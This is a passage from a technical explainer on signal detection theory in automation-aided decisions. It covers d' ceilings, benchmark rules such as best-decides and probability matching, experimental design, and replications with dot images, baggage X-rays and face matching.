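Suppose an operator's two curves still have their centres 2 apart, but the signal curve has a standard deviation of 1.25 instead of 1. With a criterion halfway between the centres, this operator's hit and false alarm rates give a d' of 1.8. Moving the criterion one unit from there in the liberal direction lowers d' to 1.6, and moving it one unit in the conservative direction raises d' to 2.0, although the operator's eyesight has not changed. Because an aid makes operators more liberal after "signal" and more conservative after "no signal", an investigator who assumed equal standard deviations would wrongly conclude that operators see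 worse after "signal" than after "no signal".

A single hit rate and false alarm rate aren't enough to detect unequal widths. The usual check is to collect confidence ratings, which give a pair of rates at each level of confidence. Plotted in z units, these pairs fall on a straight line whose slope is the width of the noise curve divided by the width of the signal curve (0.8 for this operator). If the slope clearly differs from 1, the investigator has to compute the ceiling from the fitted curves, most easily by simulation. In Bartlett and McCarley's images, the number of orange pixels varies by the same amount in both kinds, which makes equal widths plausible for the participants. The experimenters designed the aid's readings to have equal widths.

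The d' of an aided team needs careful reading even if the widths are equal, because it mixes two criteria. In the standard case, the ideal operator's d' is 2 whether the aid's response is "signal" or "no signal", but the hit and false alarm rates over all trials give 3.27. The increase comes from the criterion moving in step with a good aid. Random movement lowers d' instead. If an unaided operator with a d' of 2 wavered at random between criteria of −1 and +1, the pooled rates would give a d' of only 1.28. Some of an observed shortfall could therefore come from an unsteady criterion that is right on average. The comparison with the benchmark is still fair, because *Calculating Optimal d' for Aided Conditions* uses a three-step method that pools the two kinds of trial in the same way.

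### Operators who see better or worse with the aid

The benchmark takes the operator's d' from trials without the aid and assumes that it stays the same when the aid is present. An aid that marks a suspicious spot can break this assumption by telling the operator where to look. In a 1977 study by Murrell, cited by Meyer and Kuchar, people looked for a slightly longer line among 16 lines in four groups. They benefited from cues that pointed to a group, but not from cues that warned only that a long line might be present.

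If a cue of this kind raised the operator's d' from 2 to 2.5, the best possible team d' with a graded aid would be 3.91. A team that scored 3.61 would then appear optimal but fall 0.3 short.

An aid can also make the operator look less carefully. Meyer and Kuchar describe a 1974 experiment by Ingleby in which people listened for a sound while a visual cue indicated when it was likely. When the cue was highly valid, listeners seemed to pay less attention to the sound, even though the sound alone was still more informative than the cue. If an operator in the standard case let their d' slip from 2 to 1.5, the best combination with the aid would fall to 3.35. The ceiling should stay at 3.61, because an operator who kept looking could have achieved the extra 0.25, so its loss is part of the shortfall.

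The operator's sensitivity may even depend on which answer the aid gives. Papastavrou and Lehto found signs of this in a 1995 experiment, and Meyer and Kuchar suggest that people may examine the evidence more carefully after an alert. Response times also suggest that the aid affects the judgment process itself. In *Automated decision aids*, Loft (2023) studied people looking for conflicts between aircraft in an air traffic control task. When they answered correctly despite wrong advice, they were slower than on matching trials without an aid.

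To look for such changes, an investigator can calculate the operator's d' separately for trials on which the aid answered "signal" and trials on which it answered "no signal", and compare both with the unaided d'. But correlated errors can also lower d', because the noise images that fool the aid tend to fool the operator too. With ρ = 0.5 in the standard case, the operator's signal and noise distributions would be only about 1.1 apart after "signal" instead of 2, even if the operator tried just as hard. To tell whether correlation or reduced effort is the cause, the investigator can run the aid silently on the unaided trials and sort them by its hidden answer. If d' falls there too, the cause is correlation.

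The unaided baseline can also shift over the course of a session. *Exploring the Performance Consequences of Target Prevalence and Ecological Display Designs* (Kneeland, Houpt and Bennett) compared several displays in a speeded judgment task, with and without an automated aid. Performance with each display depended strongly on when in the session participants used it. A d' measured in the first half hour may therefore not predict the same person's d' in the second half hour well.

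Bartlett and McCarley's experiment avoids most of these problems. The evidence is spread across the whole image, so participants don't need to look anywhere in particular, and half of them did the aided block first. But the experiment doesn't rule out reduced effort.

### Rare signals and unequal costs

In most real detection jobs, signals are rare. When 5% of trials contain signals, an unbiased aid with a d' of 3 is right on 93% of trials, but only 42% of its "signal" answers are correct. The ideal operator therefore uses more conservative criteria, +0.15 after "signal" and +2.79 after "no signal". This operator agrees with 41% of the aid's "signal" answers, compared with 97% in the standard case. An investigator who didn't know the base rate might well call the low agreement disuse.

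The table shows what several strategies would produce in 1,000 trials with 50 signals.

| Strategy | Misses | False alarms | d' | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the aid | 3 | 63 | 3.00 | 93.3% |
| Uses the standard case's best criteria (±1.32) | 3 | 49 | 3.27 | 94.9% |
| Always answers "no signal" | 50 | 0 | 0 | 95.0% |
| Ignores the aid, with the best single criterion | 34 | 6 | 2.00 | 96.0% |
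| Uses the best criteria for 5% signals | 12 | 8 | 3.07 | 98.0% |

The strategy with the highest d' makes two and a half times as many errors as the best one, so d' is the wrong thing to maximise when signals are rare. It also becomes unreliable for comparisons with the aid alone, which should be made in errors instead. At 1% signals, an ideal operator's pooled d' would be about 2.9, below the aid's 3.00, although this operator would make far fewer errors than the aid.

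The benchmark should also account for how bad each kind of error is. Meyer and Kuchar's formula for the best criteria multiplies the odds against a signal by how bad a false alarm is relative to a miss. At 5% signals the odds are 19 to 1 against, so if a miss were 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the two would cancel and the best criteria would be ±1.32 again. Missing a tumour may be more than 19 times as bad. An operator who agrees with 41% of alarms could therefore be ideal or negligent, depending on a ratio that somebody has to choose and that many workplaces have not written down.

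Meyer and Kuchar assume that the operator's payoffs match those of the whole system and don't depend on whether the alarm sounded. But a plant operator who misses a fault after an alarm may get more blame than one who misses it when no alarm sounded, which would give operators a reason to comply with alarms more than is optimal under the benchmark. Meyer and Kuchar also assume that events are independent over time, which is false whenever a fault persists until someone repairs it.

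The designer's choice of the aid's own cutoff matters as well. Sorkin and Woods showed that the usual practice, which is to choose the cutoff that gives the aid the best hit and false alarm rates by itself, does not give the best performance for the pair. (In the symmetrical standard case the two happen to coincide.)

### What the operator knows about the aid

The ideal operator sets the two criteria from the aid's true reliability, but a real operator has to estimate it. If an operator in the standard case believes the aid is right 80% of the time but otherwise combines the evidence perfectly, their criteria will be ±0.69 instead of ±1.32, and the team's d' will be 2.99, no better than copying the aid. If they believe it is right 70% of the time, d' will be 2.67.

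An operator could easily underestimate the aid's reliability by this much. Operators who never learn the right answers can see only how often the aid agrees with them, which in the standard case is 80% of the time. If they blame the aid for every disagreement, they will conclude that it is 80% reliable. Feedback quickly improves the estimate. After 50 trials, the observed accuracy of a 93% reliable aid will typically be within about four points of its true reliability, and an operator who estimated 86% would lose only about 0.1 d'.

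Bartlett and McCarley's participants were given the 93% figure, 50 aided practice trials and feedback on every trial, so ignorance of the aid's reliability is a weak explanation for their shortfall of 0.69. They may have read the figure and not acted on it, but that would be a failure to use information, not a reason to lower the ceiling. Where nobody has tested the aid and nobody learns the outcomes, the ceiling for a well-informed operator still measures what the pair could achieve. It is an unfair standard for the operator in that case, and the remedy is to test the aid.

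When signals are rare, even an accurate reliability figure can mislead an operator who takes "93% reliable" to mean that 93% of alarms are correct. If signals make up 5% of cases, that operator would keep the criteria of ±1.32 and make two and a half times as many errors as necessary.

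## Running the comparison in the laboratory

To measure a shortfall, an experimenter needs three numbers for each person: their d' without the aid, the aid's d', and their d' with it. Bartlett and McCarley's 2017 procedure is worth copying. It takes 45 minutes on a computer, and almost every detail helps prevent an error in one of the three numbers.

### Choosing the images and the aid

The task of judging orange and blue dots came from a 2004 study by Voss, Rothermund and Voss. Nobody needs training to tell orange from blue, so any student with normal colour vision can take part. The experimenter controls the difficulty with a single number, the probability that a dot has the dominant colour. At Bartlett and McCarley's setting of 0.52, people make plenty of errors that the aid could help prevent. A program can make as many images as the experiment needs. There were 300 images for the 300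 trials of a session, so nobody had to see an image twice and perhaps remember the answer.

All participants saw images of the same difficulty, so some had a higher d' than others, and the best d' they could reach with the aid differed too. With a graded aid whose d' is 3, the best possible d' is 3.16 for an operator with a d' of 1 and 4.24 for an operator with a d' of 3. Every participant therefore worked both with and without the aid, because this limit has to be calculated from each person's own unaided score.

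Experimenters can instead adjust the difficulty to each person. Murray, Patel and Yee (2015), in *Posterior Probability Matching and Human Perceptual Decision Making*, asked people to tell apart faint black and white discs in visual noise. Their program raised and lowered the contrast according to each person's answers, which kept everyone close to 71% correct. If Bartlett and McCarley had done the same, all their participants would have had about the same ceiling.

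Simulating the aid let the experimenters set its d' at exactly 3. With a real classifier, they would have had to test it on many images to find its d'. Simulation also kept the aid's errors independent of the participants' errors, and the cover story about chemical tests gave participants a reason to expect this independence.

The aid also has to be accurate enough that using it measurably improves performance. In the standard case, perfect use of the yes-or-no aid raises d' by 1.27 compared with ignoring it. If the aid's d' were 0.5, even a graded display would raise the best possible d' only to 2.06, and in an experiment of ordinary size, perfect use of the aid would be indistinguishable from ignoring it.

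The instructions stated that the aid was 93% reliable and that participants were free to disagree with it. If participants had felt obliged to agree, the experiment would have measured their obedience rather than how well they used the aid.

### The order of trials and blocks

Each trial began when the participant pressed a key. After one second the aid's answer appeared, and a second later the image replaced it and stayed until the participant responded. Showing the answer first gave participants time to read it and matches the order the contingent criterion model assumes. The order may not matter much. Bartlett and McCarley cite a 2006 study that found people depend on an aid to a similar degree either way, and *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* found that changing the timing of the aid's answer made little difference.

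On unaided trials, the message "Waiting for sample" replaced the aid's answer. Without this message, the aided trials would have had an extra second of warning before the image, and any difference between the conditions could have come from the timing.

Participants practised for 50 trials alone and 50 with the aid, and the researchers discarded these trials. Each person then did one block of 100 trials alone and one with the aid. Half did the aided block first, so that practice and fatigue would affect both conditions equally. Suppose practice raised a person's own d' from 2 to 2.3 between the blocks. If everyone did the unaided block last, the calculated ceiling for a graded aid would be 3.78 instead of 3.61, and the shortfall would look 0.17 too large. If everyone did the aided block last, practice would raise the aided scores and the shortfall would look too small.

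Participants received feedback after every response in both blocks. They needed it only in the aided block, to learn how good the aid was, but omitting it from the unaided block would have made feedback another difference between the conditions.

### From counts to estimates

If a participant recognises all 50 orange images in a block, the hit rate is 1 and z(1) is infinite, so d' cannot be calculated. Bartlett and McCarley therefore added 0.5 to each participant's counts of hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections, a standard correction. A hit rate of 50 out of 50 becomes 50.5 out of 51, or 0.990, and the highest possible d' in a block of this size is 4.67.

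Leaving out people with perfect rates would be a mistake, because they are the best performers. In the standard case, about one in seven ideal users of a yes-or-no aid would have a perfect hit rate or no false alarms over 100 trials. The correction introduces little error by comparison, since an ideal user with a true d' of 3.27 would average 3.24 over many such blocks.

The researchers excluded anyone with an unaided d' below 0.5, which is about 60% correct, because they thought such a person had probably not understood or followed the instructions. Someone pressing keys at random would reach this cutoff only about once in 40 sessions, and someone with a d' of 2 would almost never fall below it. The rule removed four people from the first experiment and one from the second. Analyses that included these people gave the same pattern of results.

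A rule for excluding participants should use only their unaided scores. Excluding people for scoring badly with the aid would remove those who used it worst, and much of the measured shortfall with them.

For each remaining participant, the researchers subtracted the person's aided d' from the d' that each benchmark predicted. They then used a Bayesian method to estimate the average of these differences. The method starts from a deliberately vague assumption about the average and about how much people vary, then updates it with the data to give a probability distribution for the average. Each 95% interval below has a 95% probability of containing the true average, given the model. Bartlett and McCarley call a difference "credible" if its interval excludes zero, and "decisive" if more than 99% of the probability lies on one side of zero.

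These are statements about averages. A single session can't show whether a particular operator neglects the aid, because a d' from 100 trials has a standard error of about 0.3 and one person's shortfall has a standard error of about 0.4. In their main experiment, Murray and colleagues had three practised observers each do 33 blocks of 300 trials, which measures individuals precisely, but three people are too few to describe the typical operator. In the first orange-and-blue experiment, the measured shortfalls had a standard deviation of about 0.6 across people, and measurement error accounts for less than half of that variance. More participants would therefore improve the estimate of the average more than longer sessions would.

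### What the three experiments found

The experiments differed in only two respects. The aid reported the strength of its evidence in the first and third experiments but not in the second, and participants earned points for correct responses only in the third. Neither change detectably affected how much the aid helped.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People tested | 40 | 37 | 36 |
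| People analysed | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| Hit rate, alone | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Hit rate, with aid | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| False alarm rate, alone | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| False alarm rate, with aid | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Gain in d' from the aid | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.58 |

The aid clearly helped in all three. The average gain in the pooled data was 0.54, with a 95% interval from 0.40 to 0.67. An ideal operator would have gained about as much from a graded aid that was far worse, with a d' of 1.6 and accuracy below 80%.

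The next table compares the pooled scores with each benchmark. A positive number means that participants fell short of it.

| Benchmark | Benchmark minus observed d' | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal weighting | 1.00 | 0.89 to 1.12 |
| Equal weighting | 0.92 | 0.80 to 1.03 |
| Optimal contingent criterion | 0.69 | 0.57 to 0.80 |
| "No" only if both say no | 0.46 | 0.34 to 0.57 |
| Best-decides | 0.29 | 0.17 to 0.41 |
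| Probability matching | 0.11 | −0.01 to 0.22 |
| Coin flip | −0.27 | −0.38 to −0.16 |

The figure of 1.00 includes the second experiment, where optimal weighting was impossible. Measured against the appropriate ceiling for each aid, the three shortfalls were 1.06, 0.65 and 0.97. Participants performed about equally well in all three cases, and the second shortfall is smaller almost entirely because its ceiling was lower.

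On average, participants would have done better by copying the aid on every trial. The evidence for this is decisive when the data from all 108 people are pooled, but weaker in the separate experiments. The gap from best-decides was 0.37, 0.25 and 0.24 in the three experiments, and the interval for the third reached zero.

Probability matching came closest, so Bartlett and McCarley suggest it for rough forecasts. In these experiments it would have slightly overestimated d'. The rule may not hold for aids of other reliabilities, and it is suitable only for forecasting d', because participants' criteria after each of the aid's two answers did not fit it.

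Calculating d' from the average hit and false alarm rates in the first table can give misleadingly low values. For the first experiment, those averages correspond to a d' of 2.0 alone and 2.6 with the aid. But best-decides predicts a d' of 3 for everyone less sensitive than the aid, so a shortfall of 0.29 from that prediction means that the average aided d' was at least 2.7, and the average unaided d' about 2.2. The z-scale stretches as rates approach 0 or 1, so averaging people's rates and then converting to d' gives a lower figure than converting each person's rates and then averaging.

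### Three ways to express a shortfall

The table above uses the simplest measure, a difference in d'. This measure is convenient for comparing rules, but it gives little idea of how serious a shortfall is.

Researchers who study vision and medical imaging usually report efficiency instead:

efficiency = (observed d' / best possible d')²

*Discrimination tasks in simulated low-dose CT noise* describes this squared ratio as the fraction of the task-relevant information that the observer uses. The study calculates it for each person and then averages the results. It squares d' because squared d' adds up as information does. In the standard case the operator contributes 4 units and the graded aid 9, so the best combination has 13. An operator who ignores the aid uses 31% of the total, and one who copies it uses 69%. A team with a d' of 2.6 uses 52%. Without the squaring the same team would score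 72%, so it helps to check which ratio a paper reports.

Anyone quoting an efficiency also needs to say which ceiling it is measured against. In imaging research, the ideal observer usually makes perfect use of the image. A program that counted the dots in Bartlett and McCarley's images would have a d' of about 20, so a person with a d' of 2 would be about 1% efficient by that standard. Benchmarks for aided decisions instead take the operator's eyesight as given and measure only how well the operator combines what they see with the aid's output.

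A related measure is the share of the available gain that participants achieved. The pooled participants gained 0.54 from the aid and fell 0.69 short of the optimal contingent criterion, so they achieved 44% of a possible gain of 1.23.

Percentage points are easier to explain to someone deciding whether to buy an aid. For an unbiased observer, and equally common signals and noise, Murray and colleagues give the conversion as

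proportion correct = Φ(d' / 2)

where Φ is the reverse of z and turns a position on the bell curve back into a proportion. A team with a d' of 2.6 is right on 90.3% of trials and the best user of a yes-or-no aid on 94.9%, so the shortfall is 4.6 points.

Φ can also convert accuracy into a d', but Murray and colleagues point out that the result is strictly meaningful only if the observer decides by comparing evidence with a criterion. An operator who copies the aid on some trials and ignores it on others does not decide this way. That team's d' still summarises its performance, but it is not the distance between any two evidence curves.

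Which team ranks worst can depend on which of these measures is used. Each of the three invented teams below has a graded aid and does better than its operator would alone.

| | Hard images | Medium images | Easy images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's d' alone | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Aid's d' | 1.0 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Best possible d' | 1.12 | 2.92 | 5.00 |
| Observed d' | 0.60 | 1.70 | 3.50 |
| Shortfall in d' | 0.52 | 1.22 | **1.50** |
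| Efficiency | **29%** | 34% | 49% |
| Shortfall in percentage points | 9.4 | **12.5** | 3.4 |

The team with easy images has the largest shortfall in d' and the smallest in percentage points. It makes 4.0 errors per 100 trials, more than six times the lowest possible rate of 0.6. Whether its shortfall is the worst of the three depends on how serious an error is.

Percentage points suit a decision about whether to install an aid, if someone recalculates them for the real frequency of signals. Efficiency suits comparisons between tasks of different difficulty, but it is unreliable when the best possible d' is small, because a small measurement error then changes the ratio a lot and squaring makes even a negative d' yield a positive efficiency. An experimenter who claims that the shortfall grows or shrinks across conditions should check that the claim holds in more than one unit.

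### Mistakes that create or hide a shortfall

Chance can make even people who use the aid perfectly appear to fall short. A simulated aid that is right 93% of the time on average will be right on 90 or fewer trials in about one of every eight 100-trial lists. If every participant got the same unlucky list, ideal users of a yes-or-no aid would score a d' of about 2.9. An experimenter who assumed that the aid's d' was 3 would expect 3.27 and report a shortfall of about 0.3 that no user could have avoided. The experimenter can prevent this by drawing a new list for each participant, so that the luck averages out, or by calculating the ceiling from the aid's actual hits and false alarms.

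Images that are too easy have a similar effect. With 50 images of each kind, the highest measurable d' is 4.67, so the best possible team in the right-hand column of the table above could not score its true d' of 5.00. The ceiling comes from a formula that has no such limit, so the difference would look like poor use of the aid.

A noisy baseline inflates the best-decides benchmark in particular, because the benchmark takes the higher of two d' values. Suppose an operator and an aid both have a true d' of 3. The operator's measured d' from 100 trials will sometimes be too high and sometimes too low, but the benchmark uses it only when it is too high. The prediction then averages about 3.15, and a team that performs as well as its better member appears to fall 0.15 short. In Bartlett and McCarley's experiments, most participants had a d' well below the aid's, so this bias can explain little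 of the 0.29 shortfall.

Averaging the ceilings as d' values but the teams' performance as hit and false alarm rates is an easy mistake to make in a spreadsheet. If two teams perform exactly at their ceilings, with d' values of 2 and 4, the ceilings average 3.00, but the teams' averaged hit and false alarm rates convert to a d' of only 2.67. Subtracting one from the other gives a shortfall of 0.33, although neither team has one.

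Other errors hide a real shortfall. If participants find the unaided block dull and stop trying, their measured d' might be 1.5 when they are capable of 2. The calculated ceiling for a graded aid is then 3.35 instead of 3.61, so the shortfall is underestimated by about a quarter of a unit. Feedback on every trial and short blocks help to prevent this.

A small sample can also hide a shortfall. With 10 participants who varied as much as those in the first experiment, the 95% interval around the average shortfall would extend about 0.4 either side. A team that did 0.29 worse than its aid would be statistically indistinguishable from one that matched it, and an experimenter could wrongly report that operators were using the aid well.

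## Repeating the comparison with better aids and harder tasks

Bartlett and McCarley's 2017 study used one aid and images of one difficulty, so the gap they found could reflect a general weakness in how people use advice, or it could occur only with aids much better than their users. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* (2021), they therefore used the same task to test aids that were 60%, 85% or 96% reliable.

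The 85% and 96% aids improved people's d', and the 60% aid did not. People came close to the best possible performance with the 60% aid, but their efficiency dropped as the aid got better.

### Why a weak aid makes people look good

An unbiased aid that is right 60% of the time has a d' of only 0.51. An operator with a d' of 2 who used it perfectly would shift the criterion by 0.2 to favor the aid's answer and reach a d' of 2.04, or 84.6% correct instead of 84.1%. An operator who ignored the aid would have a d' only 0.04 lower, and so would seem to use it almost perfectly. With 100 trials in each condition, an experimenter would need more than 800 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain this small.

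Bartlett gives the same explanation, that the best strategy approaches ignoring the aid as its reliability "goes to zero", though strictly this happens as reliability approaches 50%. An aid with zero reliability would always be wrong, so an operator who reversed all its answers would never make a mistake.

The table shows what several strategies would produce for an operator with a d' of 2.

| Strategy | 60% aid | 85% aid | 96% aid |
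|---|---|---|---|
| Best criterion for each answer | 2.04 | 2.64 | 3.66 |
| Always shifts the criterion by 0.6 | 1.90 | 2.58 | 3.01 |
| Ignores the aid | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Copies the aid | 0.51 | 2.07 | 3.50 |
| Probability matching | 1.03 | 2.06 | 3.40 |
| Coin flip | 1.17 | 2.04 | 2.57 |

Probability matching came closest to people's d' in 2017, but with the 60% aid it predicts a d' of 1.03, about half of what the operator achieves alone. People who performed near the optimum can't have been using this rule, so it is a poor predictor of performance with weak aids.

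The 85% aid is about as good as this operator, and the bottom four strategies all give a d' between 2.00 and 2.07. Participants still improved with this aid. If their own d' averaged about 2, as in the earlier experiments, neither coin flips nor probability matching would explain the improvement. Participants probably took some account of how strong their own impression was on each trial.

### An operator who treats every aid alike

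The hypothetical operator in the second row of the table moves the criterion by 0.6 towards the aid's answer, whatever the aid's quality. That figure is close to what people did in 2017. In those experiments Bartlett and McCarley found that participants' criteria after "signal" and after "no signal" were about 1.3 apart, or 0.65 either side of the middle, which is roughly half the ideal distance. (A steady shift of 0.65 would explain only about half of their shortfall, so the real participants were doing something less efficient than this.)

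A shift of 0.6 is optimal for an aid that is 77% reliable, but it is misuse with a less reliable aid and disuse with a more reliable one. An operator who always shifts by 0.6 does slightly worse with the 60% aid than with none, comes within 0.06 of the optimum with the 85% aid, and falls about 0.65 short with the 96% aid. This reproduces the large gap with the 96% aid. It fits people's performance with the 60% aid less well, since their efficiency was highest with that aid. An operator who cut the shift to 0.4 for the 60% aid would lose only 0.04, so people may have reduced their shift a little when using it.

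They would have needed to adjust a great deal, because the weight an aid deserves rises faster than its accuracy percentage suggests. Raising accuracy from 60% to 85%, a gain of 25 points, increases this operator's best shift by 0.66. Raising it from 85% to 96%, a gain of only 11 points, increases the best shift by 0.72, because errors fall from 15 to 4 per 100 cases and the odds that any given answer is right are much higher.

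People also misjudge an aid's reliability when they are told it as a percentage. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, describe an experiment by Barg-Walkow and Rogers in which three groups used an aid that was 75% reliable. The experimenters told one group that it was 60% reliable, another 75% and the third 90%. The groups told 60% and 75% both underestimated the aid's reliability, even though 75% was correct. The group told 90% gave more accurate estimates.

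There is also evidence that people rely too heavily on poor aids. An ideal operator gains at least a little from any aid that is better than chance. But Wickens and Dixon, cited by Zhang and colleagues, estimate that automation may be worse than none when its reliability is below about 70–75%. An operator with a d' of 2 who always shifted by 1 would break even at 72%, so we would expect a threshold near there if people don't discount weak aids enough. Participants in the 2021 study must have relied on the 60% aid less than this, because a shift of 1 would have lowered their d' to about 1.6.

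### Harder images and the same aid

Munoz Gomez Andrade and colleagues varied the difficulty of the task as well as the reliability of the aid. Their 127 participants worked with and without an aid, and each participant had only one level of difficulty and one level of reliability. This design prevents experience with a bad aid from affecting someone's view of a good one, but it also makes the groups small. Even with just two levels of each factor, there would be about 32 people per combination. If they varied as much as the 2017 participants, differences of less than about 0.3 d' between groups would be hard to detect.

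The researchers had predicted that people would use the aid less efficiently as it became more reliable or the task became harder, and the results supported both predictions. Participants fell short of the optimum throughout. The researchers' explanation is that people don't increase their dependence on the aid enough when it improves or when their own task gets harder.

An experiment like this needs an accurate ceiling at every level of reliability. For an operator with a d' of 2, Meyer and Kuchar's shortcut puts the ceiling 0.05 too low for the 60% aid and 0.10 too high for the 96% aid. Using it instead of the three-step method in *Calculating Optimal d' for Aided Conditions* would therefore overstate by about 0.15 how much the gap grows from the 60% aid to the 96% aid.

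On hard images the operator should almost never overrule the aid, which is a simpler strategy than the best one for easy images. Halving the operator's d' doubles the best criterion shift, from 1.32 to 2.64 with the 93% aid. At that shift, an ideal operator with a d' of 1 would catch about one in 60 of the aid's errors, and the team's best d' is 3.00, the same as for copying the aid.

The next table shows how the operator who always shifts by 0.6 would do on the harder images, with a d' of 1.

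| Aid | Best shift | Best possible d' | d' with a shift of 0.6 | Percentage points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 1.08 | 1.06 | 0.3 |
| 85% | 1.73 | 2.12 | 1.71 | 5.2 |
| 96% | 3.18 | 3.50 | 2.06 | 11.2 |

On the easier images, the same habit lowers performance by 1.7, 0.5 and 3.3 points. The worst combination is a hard task with an excellent aid, where the operator makes 15 errors per 100 trials and the aid alone would make 4. One fixed habit is enough to produce the pattern that Munoz Gomez Andrade and colleagues found, but other habits could too. Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues had already varied difficulty to compare such explanations in *Identifying inefficient strategies in automation-aided signal detection* (2023).

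Zhang and colleagues report that earlier studies often found greater dependence on automation in difficult tasks. The gap can still widen as dependence rises. Suppose an operator with the 93% aid shifts by 0.66 on easy images, half the ideal amount, and by 1.0 on hard ones. The operator adjusts in the right direction, but the ideal shift doubles, and the gap grows from 0.32 to 0.54.

Overconfidence could be one cause. Someone whose d' is 1 but who thinks it is 2 will shift by 1.32 with the 93% aid and reach a d' of 2.74 instead of 3.00, even if they understand the aid perfectly. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found a similar effect in an online fact-checking experiment. People responded too little to an AI system's predictions, more because they overrated the precision of their own information than because they underrated the AI. The loss of 0.26 in the example is small compared with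 the losses people usually show, which suggests that overconfidence can't be the only cause with a detection aid.

### When the images are hard for the aid too

These calculations hold the aid's performance constant while the operator's gets worse. This is easy to do in a laboratory with a simulated aid, but a scan that is hard for a radiologist may also be hard for the software. *Transparent systems, opaque results*, a study of decision aids for avoiding collisions at sea, draws on a model by Wickens and colleagues of what determines people's dependence on an aid. The model treats the aid's reliability and the difficulty of the problem the automation faces as separate factors.

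Suppose harder images halve both sensitivities in the standard case, from 2 to 1 for the operator and from 3 to 1.5 for the aid. The aid is then right 77% of the time, and the best shift is 1.23, close to the original 1.32. An operator who still shifted by 0.66 would fall only 0.11 short, compared with 0.32 on the easy images. The finding that difficulty widens the gap should therefore apply where the aid has an advantage the operator lacks, such as a different sensor, but it may not apply where both work from the same poor image.

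### Gains and gaps

Studies of whether aids are more useful in difficult tasks have had conflicting results. Zhang and colleagues cite one study in which automation improved performance on difficult tasks, another in which it made problem-solving worse, and a third, by Kneeland and colleagues, in which difficulty made no difference.

Some of the disagreement may come from the choice of comparison. With the 93% aid, the operator who always shifts by 0.6 gains 0.89 d' from the aid on easy images and 0.97 on hard ones, so a researcher comparing aided with unaided performance would conclude that difficulty hardly affects the aid's benefit. But the gap between this operator and the best possible performance grows from just under 0.4 on easy images to just over 1.0 on hard ones. Both results are correct, but only the second shows how much of the aid's potential benefit the operator misses.

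Zhang and colleagues' own experiments used response times to compare aided with unaided performance. In the first, 36 students in Taiwan decided whether shapes were closer to a circle or an ellipse, sometimes with advice from an aid that was right 82% or 50% of the time. Each aid had its own on-screen avatar so that participants could tell them apart. The researchers calculated a ratio that would be 1 if the advice left decision efficiency unchanged. It was generally about 1 when the advice was correct, although the aids did help in the difficult task. People responded more slowly with the 50% aid than with none. An aid that is right half the time is useless in a two-way choice, but people evidently still spent time reading its advice, and d' does not measure that time.

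When the second experiment mixed aids of different reliability at random from trial to trial, reliability had less effect on performance. This fits the idea that people adjust poorly to an aid's quality, particularly when they have little chance to learn it.

The first experiment also had an exclusion rule that could have removed people who used the aid well. The researchers dropped four people for not engaging with the task because they were right on fewer than half of the difficult trials where the 82% aid gave wrong advice. But an ideal operator whose own accuracy was below about 81% would also be wrong on most of those trials, because following the aid gives a better chance of being right and the operator can't tell when its advice is wrong.

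### Why one reliability is not enough

With an aid of 77% reliability, the operator with a d' of 2 and a fixed shift of 0.6 would reach the maximum of 2.34, so an experimenter would find no shortfall. The experimenter would report serious disuse with a 96% aid and mild misuse with a 60% aid, even though the operator behaved identically each time.

A comparison at a single reliability measures how much performance operators lose with that aid on that task, which may be all a buyer needs to know. To find out whether operators weigh the aid's advice sensibly, an experimenter has to change the aid's reliability or the difficulty of the task and check whether their criterion moves by the right amount.

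## Repeating the comparison with X-ray images, faces and medical scans

Judging images of orange and blue dots differs from the work done in airports and hospitals in ways that could matter. A knife may take up only one corner of a suitcase, the software often works from the same image as the person, and the person may have years of training. Researchers have therefore repeated the comparison with baggage X-rays, photographs of faces and chest X-rays. Some calculated the best possible combination, while others tested only whether the team beat its better member, which is the same benchmark as the best-decides rule.

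### Knives in baggage X-rays

In *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task*, Boskemper, Bartlett and McCarley asked people whether coloured X-ray images of passengers' bags contained a knife. People did the task with and without an aid that was right 93% of the time and gave a yes-or-no answer in text. Across three experiments, the researchers varied the timing of the aid's answer, the certainty of the target and how often a knife was present.

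People's performance was closest to that of the coin-flip rule, the least efficient rule the researchers tested, and was about the same in all three experiments. With the dots, people had beaten the coin-flip rule by 0.27 d'. In the standard case, an operator at the coin-flip level makes 11 errors per 100 images, while the aid alone makes 7 and the best user of the aid makes 5.

The need to search may be part of the reason. With the dots, every glance gives some evidence about the whole image, but someone who sees no knife in a bag may not have looked in the right place. Suppose half the bags contain a knife, and an operator finds 75% of the knives and wrongly reports one in 2% of the bags without knives. If the operator finds no knife, the odds that the bag contains one are still about one to four. If the 93% accurate aid then answers "knife", the odds rise to better than three to one, and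 the operator should report a knife they cannot see. Many people would presumably find that hard. The three experiments did not separate this explanation from others.

### Matching faces

Passport checks involve comparing rather than searching. The officer decides whether a traveller is the person in a photograph, which is surprisingly difficult with strangers. Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, cite error rates of 10–20% with good photographs and above 30% in more realistic conditions.

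The five experiments involved 608 people in the UK, who were recruited through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and paid £2.50 each. The researchers published their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting data. Participants first judged alone whether each of 84 pairs of photographs showed the same person, then judged 84 different pairs of equal difficulty. Half the pairs in each set showed the same person. In the second set, some participants saw a line such as "Computer says: same", while a control group saw that the computer was offline.

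The computer's answers were based on those of a real face recognition network. The network had classified all 168 pairs correctly, so for the first four experiments Carragher and Hancock created errors by reversing its answers on the pairs closest to its decision threshold. A slightly worse network would probably have got these pairs wrong.

The table shows the results for all the groups that had an accurate system.

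| System | Aided people | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with the system | Coin flip | System alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97.6% accurate, yes-or-no answer | 53 | 75.5% | 83.5% | 86.5% | 97.6% |
| 97.6% accurate, answer and similarity score | 48 | 76.2% | 86.6% | 86.9% | 97.6% |
| 92.9% accurate, people knew its accuracy | 45 | 76.6% | 84.0% | 84.7% | 92.9% |
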